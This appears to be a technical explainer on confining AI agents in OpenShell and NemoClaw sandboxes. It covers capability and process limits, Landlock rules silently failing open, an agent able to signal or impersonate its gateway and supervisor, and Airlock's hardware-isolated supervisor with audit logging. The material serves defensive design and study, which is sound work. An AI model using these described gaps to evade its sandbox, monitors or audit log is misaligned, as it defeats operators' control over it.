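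By December 2026, NVIDIA had made OpenShell responsible for capabilities in every sandbox it manages. This covers the startup process, commands an operator runs in the sandbox, and connect shells. In these sandboxes, NemoClaw's startup scripts for OpenClaw and Hermes no longer remove capabilities, verify their removal, or provide a fallback.

The old code remains only for cases where someone starts NemoClaw's image directly with container software, without OpenShell, and overrides the image's user to run as root. NemoClaw's own capability removal still works there, as does the option to fail closed. For anyone who starts the image directly, NVIDIA recommends removing all capabilities in the container software's settings, which is practical because no OpenShell supervisor in the container needs them.

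A second layer of protection can catch mistakes in the first, but the one given up here was not very independent. NemoClaw's removal of capabilities needed CAP_SETPCAP too, so it would have failed under the same conditions as OpenShell's first version. It also never reached connect shells, which were the reason for the change. If two projects keep their own capability rules, they have to keep those rules consistent. When only one team changes its rules, an operator can no longer tell from either project's documentation what a given process is allowed to do.

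Losing NemoClaw's verification matters more than losing its removal code. The optional check examined the agent's actual bounding set, but operators of managed sandboxes now rely on OpenShell to detect a failed removal. The Podman review showed that the first version of OpenShell's function would have reported success even when the removal failed.

NVIDIA has made similar changes elsewhere in NemoClaw. NVIDIA assigns containment and the sandbox's lifecycle to OpenShell. NemoClaw's policy commands edit OpenShell's live policy without saving a second copy of the intended policy. In v0.0.128, NemoClaw began creating ordinary Docker and Podman sandboxes through OpenShell as well.

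A smaller change in v0.0.130 affects messaging channels, which let people talk to an agent in apps such as Slack. When an operator removes a channel from a running sandbox, NemoClaw now cleans up the old session through OpenShell's own command facility. If that fails, NemoClaw stops instead of retrying over SSH or through the container software. With fewer routes into the sandbox, OpenShell's developers have fewer places where they must remember to apply each limit. A process that the container software starts directly could bypass OpenShell's setup function.

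The release notes for v0.0.119 to v0.0.138 have no entry for the transfer of capability enforcement. NemoClaw adopted NVIDIA's OpenShell v0.0.85 in July and v0.0.116 in a later release, but an operator cannot tell from either version number which arrangement an existing sandbox has. The operator would have to inspect the bounding sets of the sandbox's processes.

### From a cap on each process to a limit on the group

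The process limit had changed a month before the capability work. OpenShell's supervisor used to cap what it started at 512 processes, using the standard Linux resource limit. On May 21, mjamiv (2026) argued in OpenShell's pull request 1497, *Make sandbox child nproc limit configurable*, that this was too low when many sandboxes run under the same user. mjamiv tested an early version of the change on an installation with 35 sandboxes behind one gateway.

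The difficulty is that Linux compares each process's cap with the user's total. If 35 sandboxes share a user number on the host and divide a cap of 512 equally, each gets

```
512 / 35 ≈ 14.6 processes
```

That is very little for an agent that runs compilers, test suites or web browsers, especially since each thread counts toward the limit. The kernel also doesn't divide the allowance equally. If one sandbox starts a large build with 450 processes, the other 34 have 62 between them, fewer than two each. One sandbox could then stop all the others from working, even though the cap was supposed to keep any one sandbox from exhausting the machine.

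mjamiv first proposed a higher, adjustable cap with a default of 4,096. An operator could choose another number, or enter zero to keep whatever the container software had set. OpenShell would apply the cap on four start paths: the sandbox's main workload, single commands sent over SSH, interactive terminals, and file transfers.

This would have brought connect shells under the same cap as the agent, but it had two weaknesses. First, the average share would rise to about 117 processes with 35 sandboxes but would be back below 15 with 280. Second, a developer who later added a fifth start path to the existing four would have to remember to apply the cap there too.

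A maintainer, derekwaynecarr, referred mjamiv to a comment in a related discussion. mjamiv replied that the first proposal left the supervisor with too much responsibility for the process limit, and rewrote it. In the new version, OpenShell's Docker and Podman drivers ask the container software to set a group limit, 2,048 by default, on each sandbox's container. The supervisor no longer sets a cap on individual processes. derekwaynecarr merged the change on May 27 under the first proposal's title, so the heading on GitHub still describes the abandoned design.

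| Version | Where OpenShell sets the limit | Default | Average share with 35 sandboxes under one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | On individual processes | 512 | About 15 |
| mjamiv's first proposal | On individual processes, along four start paths | 4,096 | About 117 |
| Merged version | On each container's cgroup | 2,048 | 2,048 |

With a group limit, a busy sandbox cannot use up its neighbors' allowance, and OpenShell does not need to apply the limit on each start path. A memory limit alone is not enough because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, a group can easily use up the available processes without reaching it.

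The new limit applies to each sandbox separately, so the total for the host can still be too high. Thirty-five sandboxes with 2,048 processes each could run 71,680 between them. An operator with many sandboxes may therefore want to lower the limit for each one or add a limit on a parent cgroup that contains them all.

The supervisor now only checks the limit in force on its cgroup, whichever driver was supposed to set it. It logs a message if the limit is missing or unlimited, and an operator can set OpenShell to refuse to start the sandbox in that case. The first version of alangou's capability change, written a month later, had no such check on its result.

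On Kubernetes, mjamiv's revision instead relies on the limits that the cluster already imposes. *KEP-6063*, a proposal for changing Kubernetes, explains that an administrator sets one process limit for each machine, and that it applies equally to every pod on the machine. A limit low enough to contain a runaway agent may therefore be too low for an infrastructure service running beside it. The proposal would let each pod have its own limit, and the lower of the pod's limit and the machine's limit would take effect. It names OpenShell among the workloads that motivate the change.

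In December 2026, NemoClaw's startup script still set its own limit of 512 processes, which still did not cover connect shells. Under Docker or Podman with the default from mjamiv's change, a connect shell can go beyond 512 processes, but its processes count towards the sandbox's limit of 2,048.

NemoClaw's agents can also still end up sharing one process cap across sandboxes. Kubernetes' *KEP-5758* points out that Linux enforces this kind of cap by user ID on the host, so user namespaces help only if they give the containers different IDs there. If 35 NemoClaw sandboxes share one host user ID, their agents can run only 512 processes in total, even though each sandbox's group limit would allow 2,048.

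### Open files and issue 1452

In both June and December 2026, NVIDIA documented a limit of 65,536 open files in NemoClaw's main process tree and about 1,048,576 in a connect shell, sixteen times as many.

OpenShell's developers could not fix the open-file limit the way they fixed the process limit, because Linux has no group limit on open files. But the main objection to setting a process limit on individual processes does not apply to open files, because sandboxes under one user do not share an allowance of them. A cap of 65,536 therefore has the same effect however many sandboxes are running.

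OpenShell could also naturally set such a cap in its setup sequence, beside the resource limit that helps turn off core dumps. mjamiv's change left that protection alone. The developers would still need to decide who chooses the number, since 65,536 is NemoClaw's figure and people also use OpenShell without NemoClaw.

NVIDIA advises setting the cap on open files in the container software. Someone who starts NemoClaw's image directly can easily do this with a launch option. In a managed sandbox, OpenShell's compute driver sends the launch request to the container software. Unless the driver has a setting for open files, the operator has to change the container software's default on the host, which can affect unrelated containers. KEP-5758 proposes settings of this kind for individual containers in Kubernetes.

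NVIDIA's documentation refers readers who want to follow the open-file gap to issue 1452 in OpenShell's public tracker for bugs and feature requests. However, the issue's title is a request for a way to remove or restrict capabilities when creating a sandbox, and does not mention open files or resource limits.

NVIDIA's reference to issue 1452 may have made sense when it was written, since an issue can cover more than its title, and both the capability and open-file problems involve limits that apply to the agent but not to a connect shell. However, alangou marked pull request 2001 as closing issue 1452, and the changes listed there concern only capabilities. Merging it would close the issue without fixing the open-file gap, which NVIDIA still described as present in December, with the same reference to issue 1452. Anyone waiting for a fix would therefore need to check the open-file limit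 in a connect shell after an upgrade to confirm that the lower cap applies.

### What the open-file gap permits

According to KEP-5758, many containers with open-file caps of about a million can exhaust the kernel's table of open files on a shared machine. Programs across the machine then fail with "too many open files" errors, and the affected programs can include system services unrelated to the sandboxes. The proposal also refers to a case in which an effectively unlimited cap led to excessive memory use or crashes.

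The lower cap would help most against accidents. A faulty program that keeps opening files without closing them would hit the limit at 65,536 open files instead of a million, which may keep it from making the whole machine fail. The cap would do less against a deliberate attacker, since sixteen processes at NemoClaw's cap can together hold as many files open as one process at Docker's default. KEP-5758 likewise warns that limits on individual processes may not prevent every kind of abuse.

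The connect shell also has no process cap, so it could start more than 512 processes. That could stop NemoClaw's agents from running new commands, even in other sandboxes that share the shell's user ID on the host.

These are all forms of resource exhaustion, and none of them gives a program access to the host. The bounding-set problem was more relevant to escape, since a process that obtained CAP_SYS_ADMIN would have a much better chance of interfering with the boundary around it. But the process would first have needed a way to gain the capability despite the no-new-privileges flag, and neither alangou's pull request nor NVIDIA's documentation reports one.

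## Limits that fail without stopping the sandbox

When sandbox software cannot apply a limit, it can fail closed by refusing to start, or it can treat the limit as best effort and start without it. A best-effort sandbox can have a correct policy and a startup message that names the limit even though the limit is not in force. OpenShell's capability change would have had this problem under Podman if a reviewer had not caught it. A few months earlier, testers had reported the same kind of failure with Landlock in a released version.

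### What the testers reported

NemoClaw's testers found that Landlock failed to enforce a read-only rule, according to OpenShell's issue 803 from April 2026. They installed NemoClaw with OpenShell 0.0.26, opened a connect shell and created a file in /sandbox, the agent's home directory. Landlock should have blocked this because the policy made the directory read-only. The result was the same on all the platforms they listed, which ran Linux 5.15 and 6.8 with Landlock turned on. Linux has included Landlock since version 5.13.

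The policy had also arrived intact. NemoClaw's status output listed /sandbox as read-only and three other directories as writable, with Landlock set to best effort. During setup, NemoClaw had displayed "Landlock + seccomp + netns" (netns means network namespace) as the sandbox's protections. If Landlock was missing, only ordinary file permissions protected the sandbox's files.

On March 30, prekshivyas (2026) proposed the new read-only home directory in *fix(sandbox): restrict /sandbox to read-only via Landlock (#804)* to stop agents from creating arbitrary files or changing their own runtime environment. Within one Landlock rule set, a process gets every permission that any matching rule grants, so a read-only rule cannot take away write access that another rule gives. OpenShell's option to add the working directory to the writable paths would therefore have cancelled the read-only entry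 for /sandbox, so prekshivyas turned it off. The option was also off in the testers' policy.

### How an error became a success

In the version the testers used, the new child process switched from root to the sandbox user and then set up Landlock. It requested a rule set from the kernel, opened each directory named in the policy to add a rule for it, and applied the rules to itself. If any of these steps failed under best effort, an error handler caught and logged the failure, then returned success. The calling code then started the program as usual.

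A single missing directory had triggered the same handler in March. latenighthackathon's *fix(sandbox): skip non-existent paths instead of abandoning Landlock ruleset* described a policy that names /app on a container image without that directory. OpenShell could not open /app, so it discarded the whole rule set and started the sandbox with no Landlock restrictions. johntmyers closed the proposed fix the same day because it broke the strict setting, had no tests and assumed that a directory can only fail to open if it doesn't exist.

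OpenShell's own fix skips each directory it cannot open and applies the rules for the rest. This is safe because Landlock rules grant access, so the agent loses access to any directory OpenShell skips. But an empty rule set would block every file, and no program could run. OpenShell therefore treats an empty rule set as an error. The best-effort handler catches this error, and the sandbox starts without Landlock.

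For a policy with five separate directories, the outcomes are:

| Directories OpenShell can open | What the agent can access |
|---|---|
| 5 | All five, as the policy intends |
| 1 | Only that one |
| 0 | Every file that ordinary permissions allow |

The first four failures make the sandbox stricter, and the fifth removes the restriction. Someone would probably notice any of the first four because programs would stop working, but everything still works after the fifth.

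### The four proposed causes

OpenShell 0.0.26 already included the March fix, so issue 803 needed another explanation. It proposed four.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that followed |
|---|---|
| OpenShell opened the directories after giving up root, and the sandbox user could not open them | johntmyers confirmed the defect, but it removes Landlock only if every directory fails to open |
| The container software blocked Landlock's system calls | Nobody reported checking this on the testers' machines |
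| The library that OpenShell uses for Landlock misjudged what the kernel supported | Landlock worked in johntmyers's tests before the repair |
| The no-new-privileges flag was not set, so the kernel refused the rules | Landlock worked in johntmyers's tests before the repair |

The issue listed the first cause as the most likely. On April 10, johntmyers confirmed in *fix(sandbox): two-phase Landlock to fix privilege ordering and add enforcement tests* that the order of steps was wrong. One test there used a policy containing only paths reserved for root. With the old order, the sandbox user could not open any of them, and the sandbox lost Landlock entirely. The test passed after the fix.

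That shows OpenShell has a defect, but not that the testers encountered it. Their policy included /tmp, which ordinary users can normally open, and /sandbox, where the sandbox user had just created a file. Landlock would have failed this way only if something had stopped that user from opening directories it could otherwise use. Issue 803 lists container software, mount settings and other security features as possible causes, but neither the issue nor the discussion of the repair identifies such a restriction on the testers' machines.

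The fourth cause was reasonable to suspect because, according to *Sandbox Architecture*, OpenShell applied Landlock before seccomp and set the flag as part of the seccomp step. But johntmyers's tests with ordinary policies passed while the old order was still in place, so the kernel was accepting OpenShell's rules on at least the machine that ran them. A general fault in the library or a flag that was always missing would have made those tests fail. A cause specific to the testers' machines remains possible.

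Another possibility is that Landlock was active and its rules allowed the write. NemoClaw's status output showed the policy it had delivered, but OpenShell adds some paths before building the rules. A single rule that grants write access is enough to allow the write. Issue 803 does not include the final rules, so it does not show whether this happened.

Repeating the test with OpenShell's strict setting would have narrowed down the cause. If a setup step was failing, the sandbox would not have started and would have reported the error. If the sandbox had started and the file was still writable, the rules were probably at fault.

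### The label on process 1

Besides the writable directory, issue 803 cited the security label of process 1. The testers had found that the label was "unconfined", and the issue gave this as evidence that the sandbox was running without Landlock.

The label could not show that, because it would have been the same if Landlock had been working perfectly. johntmyers pointed out that the label belongs to AppArmor or SELinux, two other Linux security features that can confine programs, and that Landlock has no equivalent. AppArmor was active on the testers' machines, so "unconfined" most likely meant that no AppArmor profile restricted the process.

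Process 1 was also the wrong process to examine. In the spring 2026 design, process 1 was OpenShell's supervisor, and only its child processes applied Landlock to themselves. Process 1 would therefore have been outside Landlock's restrictions even in a sandbox that was working correctly.

mjamiv, who later rewrote OpenShell's process limit, made the first of these mistakes again while testing the repair. On April 11, mjamiv ran a command in a live sandbox and read that command's own label, which at least came from the right kind of process. The label was "unconfined" both before and after the repair, and mjamiv concluded that Landlock still wasn't taking effect. After johntmyers's correction, mjamiv withdrew the conclusion.

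mjamiv then compared log entries. With the repair, the log showed that the kernel supported Landlock and that OpenShell had built a rule set with 14 rules, skipping 2 of the 16 paths. A similar entry appeared each time mjamiv ran another command in the sandbox. This rules out blocked system calls on mjamiv's machine, though not on the testers'. OpenShell 0.0.25, the version mjamiv used for comparison, logged nothing about Landlock, and mjamiv took this as support for issue 803.

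The lack of log messages about Landlock in the older version is weak evidence of whether Landlock worked. OpenShell had been logging Landlock's status from the newly created child process, where its logging system did not work, so the messages would have been missing either way. The older version also could not have logged the result of the kernel support check, because the repair added that check.

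Trying to write a file is a better test, as long as ordinary permissions would allow the write. In a directory owned by root, they would refuse it with or without Landlock. johntmyers's most useful test tried a directory that the sandbox user owned but the policy left out, so the refusal had to come from Landlock. johntmyers dropped another test, which looked up a file's metadata, because Landlock does not restrict such lookups.

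By that standard, the testers' write to /sandbox was good evidence that something was wrong, because the policy forbade a write that the sandbox user's permissions allowed. The misread label does not weaken that evidence, but it made the explanation that Landlock was missing look more certain than it was.

### The writable home directory becomes intentional

The same write would not count as a failure today. At the time of the read-only change, NVIDIA's documentation stated that agents could not create arbitrary files in the home directory. By May 2026, NVIDIA described /sandbox as writable by default, called this intentional and warned that creating a file there "does not mean Landlock failed."

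NVIDIA doesn't give its reason on that page, but ericksoa, who reviewed prekshivyas's change, had foreseen a practical problem. Many developer tools store settings and caches in the user's home directory. prekshivyas had redirected several tools' files to /tmp, but any tool left out would fail under Landlock. ericksoa asked for a test with a realistic agent session before merging.

The new default does not invalidate the April report, because the policy delivered to the testers' sandbox did mark the directory read-only. But with this default, anyone who repeats their test on a current sandbox will learn nothing about Landlock.

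The current layout also makes missing restrictions harder to notice. System directories are still read-only under Landlock, but root owns them, so the agent normally can't change them even without Landlock. Root ownership can also block writes that Landlock allows. NVIDIA gives the example of /sandbox/.nemoclaw, which Landlock lists as writable but where the sandbox user cannot create files directly because root owns the directory.

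### Two-phase setup

johntmyers's repair divides the Landlock setup between the parent and the child. While it still has root's authority, the parent opens the directories named in the policy and builds the rule set. The child then gives up root and applies the finished rules to itself.

This works because the kernel checks permission to open a directory only when a process opens it. A Landlock rule refers to a directory that is already open, so the child can use the rule even if it could no longer open the directory itself. The child has to take the last step, applying the rules, because a process can apply Landlock only to itself. Applying them doesn't require root either.

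johntmyers made the change for SSH terminals and commands as well as for the main workload. Repairing only the main workload would have left connect shells with the old order.

The repair also moves reporting to the parent, where logging works. According to issue 803, the error went to "structured logs nobody reads", but johntmyers said the failures never appeared in the sandbox's logs. The parent now checks whether the kernel supports Landlock and logs the result once per sandbox.

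johntmyers's pull request was still open on April 11, but NVIDIA's later documentation describes the same two phases. At startup, OpenShell reports the Landlock version it selected and how many read-only and read-write rules it applied, so that operators can confirm what the kernel accepted.

These counts are much better evidence than a setup message that names Landlock regardless of the outcome, but they still need some interpretation. In mjamiv's test, 14 rules out of 16 could have meant that two optional directories were missing from the image, which is harmless, or that the agent had lost access to something it needed. The parent also counts the rules before the child applies them. johntmyers's revision to the repair kept best effort for that last step too, so a sandbox with this setting can still start if the kernel rejects the finished rule set.

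### Best effort and hard requirement

OpenShell calls its two settings `best_effort`, which is the default, and `hard_requirement`. They differ only when something goes wrong.

| Situation | `best_effort` | `hard_requirement` |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts every rule | Starts with Landlock | Starts with Landlock |
| OpenShell cannot open some of the directories | Starts with the remaining rules | Refuses to start |
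| OpenShell cannot open any of the directories | Starts without Landlock | Refuses to start |
| The kernel does not support Landlock | Starts without Landlock | Refuses to start |

In the kernel's documentation for Landlock, Salaün recommends a best-effort approach because developers often don't know which kernel a program will run on, and each new version of Landlock can restrict more kinds of access. The example program checks which restrictions the kernel supports and applies those. If Landlock is missing altogether, the program prints a message and continues without it. This lets the program run on old kernels while still giving users with recent ones full protection.

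This argument is strongest for ordinary applications, since few people would stop using one because their kernel is too old for Landlock. But the user of an agent sandbox may have decided to run the agent only because it would be restricted. If the sandbox starts without the restrictions, they made that decision on a false assumption.

Failing closed also causes problems. An operator with a kernel older than 5.13 could not use the sandbox. One policy often has to serve several container images, and under the strict setting a single missing directory prevents startup. OpenShell reduces this problem by skipping directories it would have added itself when the image lacks them, so startup fails mostly because of paths the operator chose. NemoClaw's optional capability check was off by default for a similar reason. People also have a reason to turn a check off everywhere if it stops legitimate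 work on many machines.

A best-effort limit is easier to defend when another limit provides most of the same protection. OpenShell fails closed if it cannot create the sandbox's network namespace, because without one the agent could bypass the proxy. In the spring 2026 design, it also installed firewall rules that immediately rejected and logged attempts to bypass the proxy. If it couldn't install those rules, it issued a warning and continued. The namespace still kept the traffic in, so the operator lost only the immediate rejection and the log entry.

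Landlock falls between these two cases. Without it, ordinary file permissions still protect system files, but the agent can reach every file the sandbox user can, including those the policy was meant to block. How much protection is lost depends on which files the image contains and who owns them, and a general default cannot account for that.

Software can also refuse to start only when a limit is completely missing. After applying Landlock, mise, a tool that manages developers' software, checks the returned status and stops if the kernel isn't enforcing the rules or if the no-new-privileges flag is off. It accepts partial enforcement, so it can still run on a kernel that supports only some of the restrictions. The same check would keep an agent sandbox from running without any enforcement, and it wouldn't require every directory in the policy to exist.

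NVIDIA recommends the best-effort setting for development and the strict setting where any gap in file restrictions is unacceptable. If a best-effort sandbox loses some or all of its Landlock rules, OpenShell now logs a high-severity security finding. This helps operators who monitor the log, but the agent is already running when they see it.

As of December 2026, NemoClaw's policy still uses best effort. NVIDIA advises operators to run NemoClaw in production on a kernel with Landlock and explains how to check for it. That check would not have revealed the testers' problem in April, because their machines had suitable kernels with Landlock turned on. An operator who wants a guarantee has to change the policy setting and create a new sandbox, because OpenShell sets file restrictions only when it creates a sandbox.

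## Separating the enforcer from the agent

A sandbox's limits depend on the software that enforces them and decides whether to allow the agent's requests. If the agent can stop that software, change its memory or impersonate it, the limits may fail even when they apply to every process. The usual defense is privilege separation, which splits a system so that the part that makes decisions runs with authority that the restricted part cannot use or influence.

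The classic example of this separation is OpenSSH, which many servers use for remote logins. An SSH server needs root's authority to log people in, but it also has to process data from strangers before they log in. If one process does both jobs, a programming error in the data handling can give a stranger control of the machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how to split such a server into an unprivileged process that handles everything arriving from the network and a privileged monitor that decides whether a login succeeds. According to OpenSSH's notes on the feature, before login the unprivileged process runs as a special user and has an empty directory as its whole file system.

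An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process still needs the monitor's approval to log in. Provos and colleagues report that the split prevented known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after they built it.

Running the enforcer and the agent as separate processes protects the enforcer only if the kernel keeps the agent from interfering with it. On Linux, that depends largely on which user each process runs as.

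### One user for three processes in NemoClaw

NVIDIA lists an arrangement without this separation among NemoClaw's known limitations: in a sandbox that OpenShell manages, the agent, its gateway process and a supervisor all run as the same sandbox user. This supervisor is evidently a NemoClaw process that restarts the gateway when it exits. OpenShell's own supervisor now runs outside the sandbox.

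According to NVIDIA, an agent with this user identity can send signals to the other two processes or imitate them. Linux normally lets a process signal any other process of the same user, and some signals pause or end the receiving process. NemoClaw's health checks might not expose an impostor, because they check only that a service is answering, not which process is answering.

OpenShell does block more direct interference. Its seccomp filter refuses Linux's debugging interface and the calls that read or write another process's memory, according to NVIDIA's June 2026 list of blocked system calls. The agent therefore cannot use those calls to modify other processes while they run.

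All three processes are also inside OpenShell's boundary, but no boundary separates them from one another. An agent that takes the place of its gateway is still subject to the sandbox's file, network and system call restrictions, and OpenShell keeps the real credentials for managed services elsewhere. The lack of separation is therefore a limitation, but not in itself a coverage gap.

NemoClaw adds some separation for one operation, restarting the agent's gateway at the operator's request. NVIDIA's August 2026 description gives these steps:

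1. NemoClaw's command-line tool looks up the sandbox in a registry on the host and generates a one-time code for the request.
2. It starts a controller program in the sandbox as root, after clearing environment variables that could inject code.
3. The controller identifies the gateway by its process number, start identity, parent, user, command line and several other details.
4. It writes an authorization for that exact process to exit. Root owns the file, and other users can only read it.
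5. It signals the gateway, waits for the restart process to start a new one, and checks that the new gateway answers.

The agent can read the authorization but cannot forge one, which is a small-scale form of privilege separation. The controller starts outside the agent's main process tree and has root privileges, so NemoClaw installs it in a fixed location that the agent cannot modify. If the controller cannot identify the gateway with confidence, it stops without reporting success.

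The restart process that acts on the authorization still runs as the agent's user. NVIDIA acknowledges that the controller can prevent accidents, such as signaling the wrong process after Linux reuses a process ID, but cannot prove where a process came from if a malicious agent runs as the same user.

For operators who need separate users, NVIDIA's alternative is to start NemoClaw's image directly as root, without OpenShell. The supervising process then runs as root, the gateway as its own user, and the agent as the sandbox user. But operators lose OpenShell's network policy and credential handling and have to replace them. Most would probably be worse off, since an agent that can impersonate other processes inside a closed sandbox is less dangerous than one that is separated from them but has open network access. NVIDIA advises keeping the managed image under OpenShell, and recreating the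 sandbox if an operator suspects that the agent has interfered with the other processes.

NVIDIA will remove the shared identity only after the oldest OpenShell version that NemoClaw supports provides either a root-owned process to manage restarts or a separate user for the gateway. OpenShell's November design still runs the whole workload as one ordinary user. Moving the supervisor out of the sandbox protects the supervisor but does not separate the remaining processes from one another.

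### Which program made a request

OpenShell's network rules apply to particular programs, so OpenShell has to identify the program making each connection. For example, NemoClaw's optional GitHub rules let only `/usr/bin/git` reach github.com.

When a process asks for a connection, OpenShell reads the kernel's record of which executable the process is running. This is more reliable than the name on the command line, because whoever starts the program can choose that name. OpenShell then follows the parent links up the process tree to find the executables of the process's ancestors. If the program is an interpreter such as Python, OpenShell also examines the command line, because the executable is the same whichever script is running. Finally, it hashes each executable the first time it is used, and refuses the connection if a later hash differs.

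A process's ancestry helps show who started it, which the executable alone cannot show. If the agent runs git, the agent's program is among git's ancestors, whereas if an operator runs git in a connect shell, the ancestors include that shell instead. Both processes run the same file as the same user, so their parent links are one of the few visible differences between them.

These checks identify the program file that made the request and the programs running as its ancestors in the process tree at that moment. They do not show a process's full history, because Linux gives a process a new parent when the old one exits. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since OpenShell first hashed it, but not that the file was trustworthy then. This matters less for system programs, because root owns them and Landlock makes them read-only. An operator can also make the checks ineffective by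 writing a rule that is too broad, and NVIDIA warns against patterns that match every program.

None of this evidence shows intent. Git makes much the same request whether it uploads a bug fix or the user's private files, and the agent chooses what Git uploads. NVIDIA warns that any host the agent can reach could receive workspace files, credentials or conversation history.

OpenShell can inspect web requests, so a rule can allow reading from a service but not deleting from it. In June 2026, however, OpenShell by default logged violations of these rules and still forwarded the requests. An operator had to turn on enforcement to block them. Even with enforcement on, OpenShell allows any request that uses a permitted method on a permitted address, regardless of the request's purpose.

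### Three places for the enforcer

In mid-2026, OpenShell's supervisor still ran inside every sandbox. NVIDIA explained that each process's identity, file access, outgoing traffic and credentials are visible there. This was privilege separation in OpenSSH's sense, because the agent gave up root and the supervisor kept it.

Running the supervisor in the agent's container created two problems. The real credentials that the supervisor received from the gateway were in the same container as the agent. The container also needed the powerful capabilities that ended up in the bounding sets of connect shells.

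By November, OpenShell had moved the supervisor to a separate runtime behind what NVIDIA calls an outer network fence. Docker and Podman turn off the agent container's networking, Kubernetes applies a network rule that allows only the supervisor's service, and the virtual machine has no network device. When the agent opens a connection, the component that remains in the sandbox intercepts the call, identifies the program and passes the request to the supervisor over an encrypted connection. The supervisor checks the policy, adds any credentials the policy allows, and opens the real connection.

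The component in the sandbox holds little that an attacker could use. It has no service credentials, and its only key is a public key, which lets it verify that it is communicating with the right supervisor but not create the token that a supervisor presents.

If the supervisor disconnects, the component in the sandbox freezes the agent. If no authorized supervisor reconnects in time, the runtime ends the workload. This is stricter than OpenShell's best-effort default for Landlock.

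A separate container still shares a kernel with the other containers on its host. Red Hat (2026) noted in July that Landlock, seccomp and OpenShell's proxy all depend on a trustworthy kernel. An attacker who can corrupt the kernel's memory can bypass all three, and can also reach the supervisor and the proxy if they run on the same kernel. Red Hat was writing about the earlier placement, but the argument still applies under Docker and Podman, where both containers use one kernel. With OpenShell's virtual machine driver, the agent has its own kernel and the supervisor runs on the host's kernel, so an attacker would also have to break out of the virtual machine.

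In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London and Microsoft take the separation further by giving the supervisor its own virtual machine. They assume that the attacker already controls the kernel underneath the agent and that the host may be helping the attacker. They built their November prototype on OpenShell.

| | Inside the sandbox (OpenShell, mid-2026) | Separate runtime (OpenShell, November 2026) | Separate hardware-isolated machine (Airlock) |
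|---|---|---|---|
| Where the supervisor keeps real credentials | In the agent's sandbox | Outside the workload | In the supervisor's own virtual machine |
| What applies the file rules | The agent's kernel | The agent's kernel | The agent's kernel and a file server in the supervisor's machine |
| What an attacker gains by controlling the agent's kernel | Control of the supervisor | Control of the supervisor if it shares that kernel, as under Docker and Podman | Control of the agent's machine, but not of the supervisor |
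| Whether a malicious host can interfere with the supervisor | Yes | Yes | It can delay or stop it, but not read or change its memory |

### How Airlock works

Airlock uses confidential virtual machines, in which the hardware protects memory and processor state even from the host. A single machine would protect the agent and supervisor from the host but leave the supervisor exposed to the agent, so Airlock uses two. The workload machine contains the agent, its tools and the broker, the paper's name for OpenShell's component in the sandbox. The Airlock machine contains OpenShell's supervisor, gateway and compute driver.

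The prototype starts an agent in four steps:

1. Each machine gives the platform's trusted firmware a policy that identifies the other machine by a hash of its starting software and settings. The firmware compares the hashes with its own measurements and sets aside a region of memory that only these two machines can access. It also removes any memory that the workload machine shares with the host and blocks further sharing. Neither machine can change its policy afterwards.
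2. The compute driver asks a small launcher program in the workload machine to create the agent's container. Everything in the container runs as an ordinary user without capabilities.
3. The supervisor connects to the broker and sends it the file policy and a request to start the agent. Connections only ever go in this direction, because the Airlock machine refuses any that the workload tries to open.
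4. The broker starts the agent under Landlock, with a seccomp filter that intercepts its network calls.

From then on, the workload machine has two channels to the outside, a socket device and a file system device. Programs in the Airlock machine serve both. The workload has no network card or disk it could use independently.

Network requests follow the same route as in OpenShell's November design, except that they cross the socket device. The agent has only fake credentials, and the supervisor replaces them with real ones in requests to approved destinations. An attacker who takes over the broker can fabricate requests, but the supervisor checks each one and is the only component that can open outside connections.

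In OpenShell, the broker in the sandbox reports which program made a request, so its reports cannot be trusted if it is compromised. The supervisor's control over destinations does not depend on those reports, and Abdollahi and colleagues claim that this control still holds after a compromise.

The file channel changes coverage more. The workload machine's entire file system comes from the Airlock machine, which checks every request to open, create or delete a file. Unlike Landlock, this check also covers the broker, the launcher and any other process in the workload machine, so it would apply to a connect shell without extra setup. Airlock refuses requests from any user not mentioned in a rule.

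Airlock can apply different file rules to different users, such as root and the sandbox user. The workload's kernel supplies the user ID on each request, so these per-user rules are only as reliable as that kernel. The overall limit on what the workload can reach does not depend on the user ID. Airlock also leaves per-process settings, such as the cap on open files, to the workload's kernel, and a connect shell could still run without them.

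### Attestation and audit

Attestation lets an outsider check what is running. The firmware issues a signed token containing its measurements, and a verifier compares them with the expected values. Airlock's token covers the Airlock machine's software, the identity of the workload machine, the memory that only these two machines share, and the ban on sharing memory with the host. The token cannot show that the agent is honest or that nobody has compromised the measured software since it started.

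The Airlock machine also logs the agent's actions. It records the policies in force, decisions about files, and connections, both as the workload requests them and as they leave the machine. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so removing or changing a record breaks the chain. The log service sends the records in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only Microsoft service. It sends a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so a verifier can tell an idle agent from a stopped log.

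A new encrypted web connection must wait until its record is in the ledger, because data can't be taken back once it has been sent. File access goes ahead immediately, and its records reach the ledger about every two seconds. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine, the ledger still holds the earlier history, except for file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups from the last few seconds before the takeover. Records written after the takeover can't be trusted, because the attacker controls the software that produces them.

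A website, such as the booking site in Abdollahi and colleagues' example, could use this to verify that a request came from an agent confined by a known policy. The check would not show whether the user wanted the booking.

### Hardware and results

Airlock is designed for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which no commercially available processor supported when Abdollahi and colleagues tested it. They used an emulator to check that the prototype worked, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost board whose chip lacks the necessary hardware. Software on the board imitated the missing features, so the timings are approximate, and the hardware isolation that the whole design depends on was absent. Abdollahi and colleagues base their security argument on an analysis of the design and report no attempt to break it.

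| Measurement | Comparison | Result for comparison | Result for Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median round trip for a signal between machines | Signals that pass through the host | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| Median round trip for a 64-byte message | Two processes in one machine | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Median round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | Two processes in one machine | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
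| Mean time for an agent task, without the log | OpenShell in one machine | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |

Airlock's firmware directly delivers the signals that one machine uses to notify the other that data is waiting, which cut the round trip by 74 percent. Large transfers got slower, with socket throughput 51 to 70 percent lower than between two processes in the same machine. Even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, was faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card, so the channel would rarely be the bottleneck for internet traffic on this board.

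For most file operations, the overhead was at most 14 percent. The exception was writing small blocks and waiting for each to be saved to disk, which took 2.5 times as long. Databases write this way, so an agent that relies on one could be noticeably slower.

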